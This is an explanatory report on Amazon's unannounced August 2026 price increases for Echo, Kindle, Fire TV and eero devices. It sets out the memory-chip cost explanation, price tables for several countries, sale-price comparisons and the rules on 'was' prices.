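# Amazon's August 2026 device price increases and the cost of memory chips

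## The price increase and the memory inside Amazon's devices

On 21 August 2026, Amazon raised US list prices by 10% to 60% on models in its Echo smart speaker, Kindle e-reader, Fire TV streaming device and eero Wi-Fi router lines. Amazon did not announce the increases, but it confirmed them when journalists asked and attributed them to the rising cost of memory and storage chips.

### How the increase came to light

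A reporter at Pocket-lint, a gadget news site, noticed in the Amazon app that the Fire TV Stick 4K Max had gone from $60 to $85, and price history showed that the other Fire TV models had gone up the same day, according to The Next Web's *Amazon raised its device prices by up to 60% overnight*. That evening the business magazine Fortune published *Amazon quietly hiked prices on Echo, Fire TV, Kindle, and eero overnight* (Herrera, 2026). Herrera checked prices across Amazon's hardware range, credited Pocket-lint with the Fire TV news, and obtained Amazon's confirmation.

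Apple and Roku, a rival maker of streaming devices, had both announced price increases in advance that summer. Amazon published no list of its changes even afterwards, so the only record is in tables compiled by journalists, which do not quite agree. The technology site The Verge listed thirteen products but left out the Fire TV Cube, and Pocket-lint covered only Fire TV. The longest list, in PhoneArena's *All of your favorite smart speakers and e-readers just got (way) pricier*, has 25 models, of which 22 went up, but no eero routers. The smallest increase on that list is 10%, for a children's version of the Echo Show 5. The smallest in The Verge's table is 11%, which is why some reports give a slightly higher minimum.

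### What Amazon said and left unsaid

Kristy Schmidt, a senior communications manager in Amazon's devices division, gave the same statement to every outlet that asked. She said the consumer electronics industry was "facing significant increases in memory and storage component costs", and that Amazon had absorbed these "for as long as we could" and had then "adjusted pricing across our product lines". She added that the company still aimed to offer good products at accessible prices. Amazon also told Fortune that it would run promotions across the range throughout the year.

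Amazon's explanation included no figures. The company did not disclose how much more it was paying for chips or which components caused which price increases. It also did not explain why it left some prices unchanged, including those of Ring cameras and doorbells, the $219.99 Echo Studio speaker, the large Kindle Scribe models and the Fire tablets.

The Scribe is hard to reconcile with a simple version of Amazon's account. Gizmodo's *Amazon’s Kindle Price Hikes Are the Most Obscene Casualty* points out that it has more memory than the cheaper Kindles, all of which went up in price. Gizmodo concludes that Amazon also considered each product's popularity and how much it earned on it. That is a reasonable guess, but it is based on the pattern of prices, not on information from inside the company.

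Amazon may have left the Fire tablets' prices alone in August because it was about to replace them with a new line, the Alexa tablets, starting in October. That cannot be the whole reason, because Amazon also replaced the basic Kindle and the Kindle Paperwhite in October, and it had raised the prices of both in August. The smallest Alexa tablet starts at $230, according to Engadget's *Everything Amazon has announced so far in October 2026* (2026), and has 4 gigabytes (GB) of working memory and at least 64GB of storage. The Fire HD 8 offered the same amounts at a list price of $129.99.

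Amazon gave no indication of how long the new prices would last, but three months later it had not returned to the old list prices on the Kindle, Paperwhite and Echo Dot. The Kindle and Paperwhite released in October start at $150 and $200, the same as their predecessors after the August increase. A new Echo Dot followed in late October at $99.99, with a built-in Wi-Fi extender and a chip that can run some AI on the device, according to Business Today's *Amazon launches 5 new Alexa devices with AI upgrades*. In late November, Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* gave the price of an Echo Dot as $80, unchanged from August.

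### Why a speaker needs memory

All four kinds of device are small computers, so each needs both storage and working memory, though its maker can economise on either. Storage keeps the operating system, the settings and any files while the power is off. It is too slow for the processor to work from directly, so when the device starts up, it copies what it needs into the faster working memory.

An Echo is a speaker with microphones that people use to talk to Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Echo Show models also have a screen. An Echo's working memory holds the running software and the last moments of sound, so that the device can recognise its wake word. Its storage keeps the software and the household's Wi-Fi password. A Kindle, which displays electronic books, keeps its library in storage, with the open book and current page in working memory.

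A Fire TV stick plugs into a television and plays video from services such as Netflix. It keeps apps in storage and uses working memory to run them and to hold the next few seconds of video in case the connection falters. Amazon (2021) credited a new processor and 2GB of working memory with making apps start faster on an earlier Fire TV Stick 4K Max. An eero router spreads a home's internet connection over Wi-Fi, often from several units placed around the house. It holds data briefly in working memory before sending it to each phone or laptop, and keeps its software and network settings in storage.

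Amazon's devices contain small amounts of memory. According to Gizmodo, the basic Kindle has 512 megabytes (MB), or half a gigabyte, of working memory and 16GB of storage, and a 4K Fire TV stick has 2GB and 16GB. Apple's HomePod mini, a small speaker similar to the Echo, has 1GB and 32GB. A high-end MacBook Pro laptop has 16GB of working memory, 32 times as much as the Kindle.

### The chips and the factories

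The working memory in these devices is DRAM (dynamic random-access memory). A DRAM chip stores each bit as a tiny electric charge in a cell made of a transistor and a capacitor. The charge leaks, so the chip must refresh it many times a second. The chip loses its data when the power goes off.

DRAM comes in generations. New laptops and servers mostly use DDR5, which followed DDR4 and, before that, DDR3. Battery-powered devices often use low-power variants of the same generations. Televisions, set-top boxes and routers use low-capacity chips from DDR4 or older generations, which the industry calls consumer DRAM. The term does not cover the memory in a consumer's new laptop. The price of an old, small chip can move quite differently from that of a new, large one.

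Storage is NAND flash. Like DRAM, it represents data as electric charge, but it traps the charge behind an insulating layer, where it stays for years without power. Flash is slower than DRAM and wears out after many rewrites, but it is far cheaper per gigabyte, which is why a Kindle can have 32 times as much storage as working memory. Flash needs a controller, a small processor that tracks where the data are and avoids worn-out cells. Low-cost devices commonly use eMMC (embedded MultiMediaCard), a single inexpensive package containing the flash and its controller. Laptops and servers tend to use faster solid-state drives, which use the same supply of flash.

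The shortage centres on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which no Echo or Kindle contains. HBM is also DRAM, but the manufacturer stacks the chips and joins them with thousands of tiny vertical wires, as Consumer Reports' *Why Are Prices for Cars and Tech Suddenly Spiking?* explains. The stack sits right beside an AI processor and feeds it data much faster than ordinary memory could.

HBM affects the price of a smart speaker because the same factories make HBM and the memory in the speaker. A memory plant builds circuits on silicon wafers and cuts them into chips. DDR4, DDR5 and HBM all use the same basic cell, and much of the same machinery produces them. They differ in the circuitry around the cells, and HBM requires extra steps to make the vertical connections and stack the chips. A manufacturer can therefore choose, within limits, which type of memory to make from its wafers, but a wafer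 used for HBM yields no chips for routers.

Flash differs more from DRAM in how it is made. Its cells are stacked in many layers and need different equipment, so a flash line cannot quickly switch to producing DRAM. But Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, the three big DRAM makers, also produce flash, and they decide which of the two gets new buildings and machines. All three have shifted production towards the memory that AI data centres need, which, according to BGR's *Amazon Devices Just Got A Lot More Expensive*, is leaving less room for consumer parts.

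Memory figures can be hard to compare because journalists often use "memory" for both DRAM and storage, and the industry usually measures DRAM chips in gigabits rather than gigabytes. Herrera, for instance, mentions an Xbox console with 2 terabytes of memory, which is its storage. Eight gigabits make a gigabyte, so the Kindle's 512MB is 4 gigabits, which can fit on one chip, and the Fire TV stick's 2GB is 16 gigabits.

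### Prices and costs

The 60% increase on the Echo Dot applies to its list price, the regular price that a maker sets or recommends outside promotions. On a given day, buyers can pay far less than the list price for Amazon's devices. Days after the increase, Tom's Guide's *Amazon’s device prices just went up* reported that the Fire TV Stick HD was selling for $17, although its list price had just risen from $34.99 to $39.99. That is a 51% discount from the old list price and a 57% discount from the new one. A higher list price can therefore make a discount look larger even when the buyer pays the same amount.

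A large manufacturer negotiates a contract price for chips with a memory maker, usually for a quarter at a time, instead of paying shop prices. DRAM contract prices rose by as much as 98% in the first quarter of 2026, according to the market research firm TrendForce, cited by Consumer Reports. At that rate, a chip that cost $5 one quarter would cost $9.90 the next.

Small lots for immediate delivery are sold at the spot price, which is more erratic. Hindustan Times reports that one company found a batch of memory modules at a broker in China but needed five days to approve the payment. By then the offer had expired, and the broker wanted 50% more. Such cases show how tight the market is, but they are a poor guide to what Amazon pays. Buyers and sellers keep their contracts confidential, so outsiders have to estimate Amazon's costs from market averages.

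A device's bill of materials is the total cost of the parts in one unit. For a smart speaker, these include the memory, processor, Wi-Fi chip, microphones, loudspeaker and casing. A rise in the cost of memory alone can increase the total. In cars, for example, memory cost roughly $50 to $100 per vehicle five years ago and costs $100 to $300 today, Edward Wilford of the research firm Omdia told Consumer Reports. If the other parts cost the same as before, that adds between nothing and $250 to the bill of materials, depending on the car. A device's list price also has to cover assembly, shipping, software and the retailer's share before there is any profit.

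### Three questions

The journalists' tables show fairly well how much US list prices rose, but not what people paid. A stick listed at $39.99 was selling for $17, so the change in what a shopper paid could be very different from the increase in the headlines.

PhoneArena's reviewer found it hard to believe that memory and storage make up enough of an Echo Dot's cost to justify a 60% price increase, when the same parts apparently added nothing to the price of the Echo Studio. The objection is reasonable, but the percentage overstates it. The Dot was cheap to begin with, so the same dollar increase is a larger percentage of its price than of a $400 display's. Amazon's business model also partly justifies the increase. Gizmodo describes the Kindle as a cheap way to draw people into buying e-books, and a company that sells hardware on thin margins has little room to absorb a jump in costs. Settling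 the question would require comparing the dollar increase in each device's memory cost with the dollar increase in its price.

Axios' *The AI price shock is here* (2026) quotes Apple blaming "the rapid expansion of AI data centers" for its own price increases in June. Amazon did not mention AI in its August statement, but three weeks earlier it had told investors that it would spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres for AI. It gave memory costs as a reason for raising that figure from $200 billion. Amazon buys memory for both its servers and its speakers, and it is unclear how much demand for servers, from Amazon and other companies, has raised the price it pays for the chips in an Echo.

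## List prices: what changed, on which devices and where

Amazon raised the US prices of at least 24 of its devices on 21 August. There is no official list, so the table below combines 22 increases found by PhoneArena with two more, both on three-packs of eero routers, from The Verge's *Amazon just hiked the prices for Echo, Fire TV, and Kindle products*. Prices are in US dollars, before sales tax.

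| Device | Old price | New price | Rise | Rise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echo Dot | $49.99 | $79.99 | $30 | 60.0 |
| Echo Dot Kids | $59.99 | $89.99 | $30 | 50.0 |
| Echo Spot | $79.99 | $109.99 | $30 | 37.5 |
| Echo Dot Max | $99.99 | $119.99 | $20 | 20.0 |
| Echo Show 5 | $89.99 | $99.99 | $10 | 11.1 |
| Echo Show 5 Kids | $99.99 | $109.99 | $10 | 10.0 |
| Echo Show 8 | $179.99 | $199.99 | $20 | 11.1 |
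| Echo Show 11 | $219.99 | $249.99 | $30 | 13.6 |
| Echo Show 15 | $299.99 | $349.99 | $50 | 16.7 |
| Echo Show 21 | $399.99 | $499.99 | $100 | 25.0 |
| Kindle (16GB) | $109.99 | $149.99 | $40 | 36.4 |
| Kindle Kids | $129.99 | $179.99 | $50 | 38.5 |
| Kindle Paperwhite (16GB) | $159.99 | $199.99 | $40 | 25.0 |
| Kindle Paperwhite Kids | $179.99 | $229.99 | $50 | 27.8 |
| Kindle Paperwhite Signature Edition (32GB) | $199.99 | $249.99 | $50 | 25.0 |
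| Kindle Colorsoft (16GB) | $249.99 | $289.99 | $40 | 16.0 |
| Kindle Colorsoft Kids | $269.99 | $299.99 | $30 | 11.1 |
| Fire TV Stick HD | $34.99 | $39.99 | $5 | 14.3 |
| Fire TV Stick 4K Select | $39.99 | $49.99 | $10 | 25.0 |
| Fire TV Stick 4K Plus | $49.99 | $69.99 | $20 | 40.0 |
| Fire TV Stick 4K Max | $59.99 | $84.99 | $25 | 41.7 |
| Fire TV Cube | $139.99 | $199.99 | $60 | 42.9 |
| eero 7 (3-pack) | $349.99 | $399.99 | $50 | 14.3 |
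| eero Pro 7 (3-pack) | $699.99 | $799.99 | $100 | 14.3 |

The published lists differ mainly in which devices they cover. The Verge's table omits the Fire TV Cube and two other Fire TV models that Pocket-lint had found, the 4K Select and the 4K Plus. It also omits the Echo Show 5, the Paperwhite Signature Edition, the Colorsoft and every children's edition.

The lists seriously disagree on only one price, the old price of the Echo Show 8. Thurrott's *Amazon Raises the Prices of Fire TV, Echo, Kindle, and eero Devices* gives it as $149.99, which would make the increase 33% instead of 11%. The other lists give $179.99, which is almost certainly right because it matches the $180 launch price that Nusca (2025) reported for Fortune in *Amazon takes the wraps off loads of new devices*.

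Some reported percentages are slightly off because of rounding. Tom's Guide's *Amazon raised prices on Echo, Fire TV, and Kindle devices* drops the cents from most prices, which turns the Echo Dot's 60% increase into 61.2%. It also lists the Fire TV Stick HD's increase as 11.4% because it rounds the old price up to $35 and the new one down to $39.

### How typical the 60% is

The Echo Dot's price rose the most, by 60%. The price of its children's edition rose by 50%, and no other device's price rose by more than 43%. The median of the 24 increases is 25%. The median in The Verge's shorter table is 20%, but adding the three Fire TV models from Pocket-lint raises it to 25%.

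The median gives a $35 streaming stick the same weight as a $700 set of routers. Someone buying one of everything in the table would have paid about $4,255 before the increase and $5,155 after it, or 21% more. By that measure, Fire TV prices rose most, by 37%, followed by Kindle at 23%, Echo at 21% and eero at 14%. Neither calculation accounts for how many of each device Amazon sells. If the Echo Dot is much more popular than the large displays, the typical buyer faced a steeper percentage increase than either figure.

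Amazon seems to have raised prices by round dollar amounts for groups of products instead of by a common percentage. The Echo Dot, Echo Spot and Echo Show 11 each went up by $30, which is 60% of the Dot's old price but less than 14% of the Show 11's. The basic Kindle, the Paperwhite and the Colorsoft each went up by $40.

The increases varied by device. Amazon raised the price of the Fire TV Stick HD by only $5 and that of the Echo Show 5 by $10. As a result, the Echo Spot, a bedside speaker with a small display, now costs $10 more than the Show 5, when it used to cost $10 less. The price gap between the Echo Dot and the Show 5 fell from $40 to $20.

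The children's editions are a further sign that Amazon did not set each increase by a strict formula. Engadget says the current children's Kindles come with a child-friendly cover and a year's subscription to Amazon Kids+, a library of children's books and apps. In August the children's versions of the basic Kindle and Paperwhite rose by $10 more than the ordinary ones, while the children's Colorsoft rose by $10 less. Memory costs alone are unlikely to explain both differences.

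### The devices that kept their prices

Amazon did not raise the Echo Studio's list price in August. It was still $219.99 on 29 October, according to ETV Bharat's *Amazon Launches Five New Alexa Devices* (2026), the same as at its launch a year earlier. Amazon now also sells a version with a built-in camera for $249.99.

The Fire tablets kept their prices until Amazon began to replace them. Popular Science's *Amazon is blowing out Ring doorbells, Blink cameras, Fire TVs, tablets* (2026) gives the Fire HD 10's list price on 30 September, two weeks before the first Alexa tablets went on sale, as $154.99, the same as in August. But the cheapest Alexa tablet costs 77% more than the Fire HD 8 did. Some of the difference pays for a better product, since the Alexa tablets have aluminium cases and, unlike the Fire tablets, run Google's app store without a workaround.

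PhoneArena lists the price of the Kindle Scribe Colorsoft, a large e-reader with a colour screen and a pen, as unchanged at $679.99, but that is about $50 above the launch price Nusca reported. The higher figure is probably for a version with more storage, although it could also reflect an earlier, unreported increase.

Ring's prices are difficult to track after August because the company updated several of its cameras in the autumn. If a camera now records at a higher resolution, its old and new prices would not be directly comparable.

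### Germany and the United Kingdom

Amazon raised its German list prices on Monday 24 August, three days after the American ones, and again made no announcement. WinFuture's *Kindle, FireTV & Co* (2026) reported increases of up to 43% that afternoon. The next day, a reporter for the technology site Notebookcheck checked the product pages and found a maximum increase of 44% (*Amazon Fire TV and Kindle list prices jump, checkout prices do not*). The table below combines those readings with five more prices from *Heftige Preiserhöhung*, on the German gadget blog appgefahren. The last column repeats the American percentage.

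| Device | Old price | New price | Rise | Rise (%) | US rise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire TV Stick HD | €44.99 | €64.99 | €20 | 44.5 | 14.3 |
| Fire TV Stick 4K Select | €54.99 | €69.99 | €15 | 27.3 | 25.0 |
| Fire TV Stick 4K Plus | €69.99 | €84.99 | €15 | 21.4 | 40.0 |
| Fire TV Stick 4K Max | €79.99 | €114.99 | €35 | 43.8 | 41.7 |
| Fire TV Cube | €159.99 | €229.99 | €70 | 43.8 | 42.9 |
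| Echo Dot | €64.99 | €89.99 | €25 | 38.5 | 60.0 |
| Echo Dot Max | €109.99 | €129.99 | €20 | 18.2 | 20.0 |
| Echo Show 8 | €199.99 | €219.99 | €20 | 10.0 | 11.1 |
| Echo Show 15 | €329.99 | €379.99 | €50 | 15.2 | 16.7 |
| Kindle Paperwhite | €169.99 | €209.99 | €40 | 23.5 | 25.0 |
| Kindle Paperwhite Signature Edition | €199.99 | €259.99 | €60 | 30.0 | 25.0 |
| Kindle Colorsoft | €259.99 | €299.99 | €40 | 15.4 | 16.0 |
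| eero 7 (3-pack) | €399.99 | €429.99 | €30 | 7.5 | 14.3 |

Notebookcheck used the discounts on Amazon's own pages to confirm new list prices of €209.99 for the Paperwhite and €89.99 for the Echo Dot. Other German tables give €219.99 and €79.99. Amazon advertised the Echo Dot at €39.99 as 56% off, which matches a list price of €89.99. With a list price of €79.99, the discount would be 50%. The Paperwhite's advertised 19% discount at €169.99 fits €209.99 and not €219.99. appgefahren also lists the Echo Dot at €89.99.

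*The £100 Firestick*, from the British TV streaming site Cord Busters, gives the old and new UK prices of the five Fire TV devices. The site did not cover the Echo or Kindle.

| Device | Old price | New price | Rise | Rise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire TV Stick HD | £39.99 | £59.99 | £20 | 50.0 |
| Fire TV Stick 4K Select | £49.99 | £64.99 | £15 | 30.0 |
| Fire TV Stick 4K Plus | £59.99 | £79.99 | £20 | 33.3 |
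| Fire TV Stick 4K Max | £69.99 | £99.99 | £30 | 42.9 |
| Fire TV Cube | £139.99 | £199.99 | £60 | 42.9 |

Amazon was running a back-to-school sale in Britain at the time, so Cord Busters expected shoppers to see the new prices only when it ended on 3 September. Argos and Currys, two large British retailers, were still showing the old recommended prices, but Cord Busters thought they would soon follow Amazon.

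German and British list prices include value-added tax, at 19% and 20% respectively. American list prices exclude sales tax, which retailers add at checkout at rates that vary by location. Comparing €64.99 directly with $39.99 therefore exaggerates the difference between the countries. The percentage increases are comparable, because a fixed-rate tax raises the old and new prices in the same proportion.

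On that basis, the median increase for the thirteen German devices was 23.5%, close to the 25% for the same devices in the US. Most of the individual increases were also within a few percentage points of each other. The exceptions were the Echo Dot, the 4K Plus and the eero 7, which rose much less in Germany, and the Fire TV Stick HD, which rose far more.

The HD stick had the smallest dollar increase of any device in the US, at $5, but the largest percentage increase of any device on record in Germany and the UK. Without tax, its price rose by about €16.80 in Germany and about £16.70 in the UK. Both increases are more than three times the American figure even before converting the currencies, although the stick's chips should cost Amazon about the same wherever it sells the device.

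### India and Australia

Amazon raised prices in India too, mostly by less. The Kindle Paperwhite went from a launch price of Rs 16,999 to Rs 20,999, according to Business Today's *Amazon introduces a price hike for Kindle, Echo, and Fire TV devices*. That is an increase of 23.5%, almost exactly the same as in Germany. The other Indian increases were much smaller:

- The Echo Show 8 rose from Rs 23,499 to Rs 24,999, or 6.4%.
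- The Echo Dot Max rose by Rs 1,000 to Rs 10,999, or 10%, half the American percentage.
- The Echo Show 5 rose by Rs 1,000 to Rs 11,999, or 9.1%.
- The Fire TV Stick 4K Plus rose by no more than Rs 500 to Rs 6,999, which is at most 7.7%. The same stick went up by 40% in the US and 33% in the UK.

Business Today asked Amazon for the reason and had received no answer when it published.

Amazon had not confirmed by 24 August whether it would make similar changes in Australia, according to the trade site ChannelNews in *Amazon Hikes Echo, Kindle And Fire TV Prices By Up To 60%*.

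### List prices since August

The August prices lasted through the autumn on the devices that journalists checked again. At the end of September, Popular Science still listed the Echo Show 11 at $249.99 and the Fire TV Stick 4K Select at $49.99. In Germany, the Echo Dot and Dot Max still cost €89.99 and €129.99 that month, according to appgefahren's *Echo Dot*.

Amazon also replaced much of the range in the autumn. The next table compares each new model's US launch price with the list prices of the closest earlier model before and after 21 August.

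| New model | Launch price | Closest earlier model | Before 21 August | After 21 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kindle | $149.99 | Kindle | $109.99 | $149.99 |
| Kindle Paperwhite | $199.99 | Kindle Paperwhite | $159.99 | $199.99 |
| Paperwhite Signature Edition | $249.99 | Paperwhite Signature Edition | $199.99 | $249.99 |
| Kindle Colorsoft | $289.99 | Kindle Colorsoft | $249.99 | $289.99 |
| Fire TV Stick 4K | $60 | 4K Select | $39.99 | $49.99 |
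| Fire TV Stick 4K | $60 | 4K Plus | $49.99 | $69.99 |
| Echo Dot | $99.99 | Echo Dot | $49.99 | $79.99 |
| Echo Dot Kids | $109.99 | Echo Dot Kids | $59.99 | $89.99 |
| Echo Show 16 | $499.99 | Echo Show 15 | $299.99 | $349.99 |
| Alexa Tablet 8 | $230 | Fire HD 8 | $129.99 | $129.99 |

Like the basic Kindle and the Paperwhite, the new Signature Edition and Colorsoft launched at the same raised prices as their predecessors, as the figures in RTTNews' *Amazon Unveils Redesigned Kindle Lineup With Color Displays* (2026) show. The new readers are thinner, and the basic model opens books up to 30% faster. Amazon charged nothing extra for these improvements, but it did not reverse any of the August increase. The cheapest Kindle and Paperwhite still show advertisements on the lock screen, and removing them costs another $20.

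The new Fire TV Stick 4K replaces both the 4K Select and the 4K Plus. At $60, it is $10 more than the Select's August price and $10 less than the Plus's. The list price of Amazon's cheapest 4K stick therefore rose from $40 in July to $50 in August and $60 in the autumn.

The Echo Dot's price rose the most. The new model costs twice what the old one did in early August, although it is more capable. Besides the Wi-Fi extender, it has a hub that connects directly to lights, locks and thermostats. It costs the same as the larger Echo Dot Max did until August. A month after the new Dot appeared, the older one still had an $80 list price, so the cheapest model in the range was still under $100.

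The Echo Show 16 is a less direct comparison. *Amazon znów rozwiązał worek z nowościami. Jest na czym oko zawiesić* (2026), from the Polish technology site Tabletowo, compares its screen with the Echo Show 15's, which is only an inch smaller. The Show 16 costs 43% more than the Show 15 did after the August increase and 67% more than it did before. Amazon also gave the Show 16 a faster processor and a better camera, and the launch prices don't separate the cost of those upgrades from the cost of memory.

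## Checkout prices: what buyers paid after the increase

Amazon discounts its own devices several times a year, often by a third or more. The main sales are Prime Day in June, one in October for members of its paid Prime programme, and Black Friday week in late November. Buyers who waited for these sales seldom paid the full list price before the increase and did not have to afterwards. In October 2025, the Echo Dot sold for $35, down from a list price of $50, according to the deals site 9to5Toys (2025).

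Between sales, though, people pay the list price. TechRadar's *The Prime Day Kindle discounts are going live already* (2026) noted on 29 September, a week before the October sale, that Kindles were still at full price in the US. Anyone who bought the basic model that day paid $40 more than they would have in July.

### The first days after the increase

In Germany, the new list prices at first made almost no difference at the checkout. On 25 August, none of the devices Notebookcheck checked was selling at its new list price. The Fire TV Cube cost €129.99, €30 less than its old list price. The Kindle Paperwhite had the smallest discount Notebookcheck mentioned, and it cost €169.99, the same as its old list price.

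The advertised discounts did change. The Fire TV Stick HD cost €26.99, and the percentage next to that price is the gap between the list price and the checkout price, divided by the list price:

- Against the old list price of €44.99, the gap is €18, or 40%.
- Against the new list price of €64.99, the gap is €38, or 58%.

The extra €20 of apparent saving is simply the increase in the list price.

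Notebookcheck recorded the prices on a single afternoon and did not publish comparable prices from the week before. Its figures show that German buyers were not yet paying the new list prices, but they are weaker evidence that no checkout price had changed.

In Britain, sale prices were higher in late August than they had been two months earlier. Cord Busters compared the prices in Amazon's back-to-school sale with those on Prime Day in June:

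| Device | Prime Day, June 2026 | Late August 2026 | Change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire TV Stick HD | £19.99 | £23.99 | +20 |
| Fire TV Stick 4K Select | £21.99 | £26.99 | +23 |
| Fire TV Stick 4K Plus | £24.99 | £36.99 | +48 |
| Fire TV Stick 4K Max | £39.99 | £47.99 | +20 |
| Fire TV Cube | £109.99 | £109.99 | 0 |

Some of that difference may come from the type of sale rather than the new list prices. Prime Day is one of Amazon's biggest sales of the year, and a back-to-school sale might well have had smaller discounts even without the price increase.

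American buyers could also avoid the increase for a while. Besides the $17 Fire TV Stick HD, Tom's Guide found the Fire TV Cube at $109, about $30 below its old list price. Other shops were slower to change their prices. Target still listed the Echo Dot at $49.99 on 26 August, according to a TechRepublic report cited by ConsumerAffairs. ConsumerAffairs said retailers may still have stock at the old price, and warned that a later offer of $59.99 would look like a good deal beside the new list price but cost $10 more than the Dot's old regular price.

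### The same sales a year apart

Comparing the same sale in 2025 and 2026 is a fairer test. The table below does this for the October sale and Black Friday week, with prices rounded to the nearest dollar.

The 2025 figures come from the October list and from a second list that 9to5Toys (2025) published in Black Friday week. For October 2026, the Echo and Fire TV prices are from Popular Science and the Kindle prices from Tom's Guide's *Prime Day Kindle deals end today*. The prices for Black Friday 2026 come from four reports:

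- TechRadar's *Amazon Black Friday deals live* for the Echo Dot and the HD stick
- TechRadar's *Black Friday Kindle deals* (2026) for the Kindles
- The Streamable's *Save up to 67% on new Fire TV devices now* (2026) for the 4K Plus and the Cube
- Horne (2026), in *Fire TV Stick 4K Select drops to its lowest price*, for the 4K Select, ten days before Black Friday

| Device | Oct 2025 | Oct 2026 | Change (%) | Black Friday 2025 | Black Friday 2026 | Change (%) |
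|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echo Dot | $35 | $40 | +14 | $32 | $40 | +25 |
| Kindle | $85 | $103 | +21 | $80 | $120 | +50 |
| Kindle Paperwhite | $125 | $150 | +20 | $125 | $130 | +4 |
| Fire TV Stick HD | $18 | $16 | −11 | $18 | $16 | −11 |
| Fire TV Stick 4K Select | no sale price | $18 | – | $20 | $18 | −10 |
| Fire TV Stick 4K Plus | $25 | $38 | +52 | $25 | $30 | +20 |
| Fire TV Stick 4K Max | $40 | $45 | +13 | $35 | no reliable price | – |
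| Fire TV Cube | $100 | $90 | −10 | $90 | $90 | 0 |

Most sale prices went up, but by much less than list prices. In October, the median change in sale price was 14%, compared with 40% for the list prices of the same devices. On Black Friday, it was 4%, compared with 36%.

Amazon sold the basic Kindle for $30 below its list price on Black Friday in both 2025 and 2026, so buyers in 2026 paid the full $40 increase. The 2026 sale price of $120 was higher than the Kindle's regular price before August. The Paperwhite's list price also rose by $40, but Amazon doubled its discount from $35 to $70, so buyers paid only $5 more than a year earlier.

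One sale is a noisy measure, however. Between October and Black Friday, the basic Kindle's price rose by $17 while the Paperwhite's fell by $20, a drop also reported by Horne (2026) in *Kindle Paperwhite falls to $129.99 for Black Friday*. Two other e-readers on the Black Friday lists had moderate increases, the Kindle Colorsoft from $160 to $170 and the children's Paperwhite from $135 to $150.

Several of the comparisons are not quite like for like:

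- The Kindles in the table are 2024 models. They were current in 2025. By the October 2026 sale, Amazon had released a new basic Kindle and was taking orders for a new Paperwhite due to ship on 28 October, according to Tom's Guide's *Amazon just launched new Kindles* (2026). Shops usually discount outgoing models more heavily, so the table may understate how much more a buyer had to pay for an up-to-date Kindle. In Britain, the new basic Kindle cost £119.99 on Black Friday, while its predecessor had cost £79.99 in June.
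- The Fire TV Stick HD is a newer version than the one on sale in 2025, so its lower price is not a discount on the same hardware.
- The 2025 lists have a "Fire TV Stick 4K" with a regular price of $50. It appears to be the stick that Amazon now sells as the 4K Plus.
- Tom's Guide's *The best Amazon Black Friday deals LIVE* gives a price of $19 for the 4K Max. No other list has it, and the page also gets the stick's list price wrong, so the table leaves it out.

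The lowest sale price for an Amazon 4K stick did not rise. The new Fire TV Stick 4K, which has a list price of $60, cost $30 in October, according to T3's *Amazon Prime Big Deal Days USA 2026* (2026). On Black Friday it cost $20, the same as the 4K Select on Black Friday a year earlier.

Tom's Guide's *Amazon Black Friday deals LIVE* said the Black Friday prices "wipe out those markups". Compared with the old list prices, that is true of the Echo Dot and the Fire TV sticks but not of the basic Kindle. For someone who always waits for a sale, the more useful comparison is with prices in the same sale a year earlier, and on that basis the claim is not true of the Echo Dot or the 4K Plus either.

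Popular Science's October list compares many of the sale prices with the same device's lowest price earlier in 2026. It includes 14 devices whose list prices rose in August, and nine of them had been cheaper earlier in the year. The Echo Dot, for example, had sold for $30. Ring's doorbells and cameras, which Amazon left out of the August increase, were mostly at or below their lowest prices of the year, and Popular Science did not mark any of them as having been cheaper before. This suggests that Amazon had not simply reduced its discounts in general. One exception was the Echo Studio, which was $5 above its low for the year even though its list price had not risen.

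How much more the average buyer paid depends on what share of buyers wait for sales, which Amazon does not publish. If half of all Echo Dots sell at the list price and half at the Black Friday price, the average price would have risen from about $41 to $60, or 46%. If nine in ten sell at the Black Friday price, it would have risen from about $34 to $44, or 30%. Both estimates assume that buyers did not change their habits, although the $80 list price gives them more reason to wait for a sale.

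### How a higher list price changes a discount

The Echo Dot's sale price was $5 higher in October 2026 than in October 2025, even though the discount had grown from 30% to 50%.

In marketing research, a reference price is the figure a shopper compares an offer with. Urbany, Bearden and Weilbaker (1988), in *The Effect of Plausible and Exaggerated Reference Prices on Consumer Perceptions and Price Search*, tested its influence with advertisements for a television. Adding a plausible regular price to the advertisement raised people's estimates of the shop's usual price and made the offer seem better value. An exaggerated regular price also improved people's view of the offer, even when they were sceptical of that price.

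The effect may be weaker for a device that goes on sale several times a year, because regular customers learn what it usually costs. They can also check past prices on the price tracker CamelCamelCamel or on Amazon's own site, as ConsumerAffairs recommends.

TechRadar's Kindle reviewer saw "a bit of sneakiness" in the higher list prices and thought the timing, shortly before the October sale, felt deliberate, but accepted that the increases might have been coming anyway. The timing is weak evidence of a motive, because Amazon has so many sales that an increase in almost any month would come shortly before one. The discounts would also look larger whatever Amazon's reason for the increases.

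### What the rules require of a "was" price

The rules distinguish a seller's own earlier price from the manufacturer's recommended price. Amazon is both the manufacturer and the main seller of these devices, so it can set a recommended price and sell below it.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's *Guides Against Deceptive Pricing* say that a former price should be one at which the seller genuinely and regularly offered the product for a reasonably substantial time. They set no minimum number of days and do not require any sales at that price. A separate part warns that advertising a reduction from a manufacturer's list price can mislead people if few sales in the area are made at that price. The Guides are not binding law, but they explain how the Commission interprets the general ban on deceptive practices. Amazon was charging full price for its Kindles in late September,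 which supports using $149.99 as a "was" price in October.

The European Union has a stricter rule for discounts from a seller's own earlier price. Under Article 6a of the Price Indication Directive, a shop that announces a price reduction must show the lowest price it charged in at least the previous 30 days, with some exceptions, such as perishable goods. In a 2024 case about the supermarket chain Aldi Süd, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an advertised percentage must also be based on that lowest price. If Amazon had already sold the Fire TV Stick HD for €26.99 during the previous 30 days, it could not have announced that price as a 58% reduction.

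Under the European Commission's guidance on Article 6a, comparisons with a recommended price fall outside the 30-day rule, provided the seller makes clear that the higher figure is a recommendation and not an earlier price. Notebookcheck describes the German list prices as recommended prices, which would put the 58% in this category. The EU's general ban on misleading commercial practices still applies.

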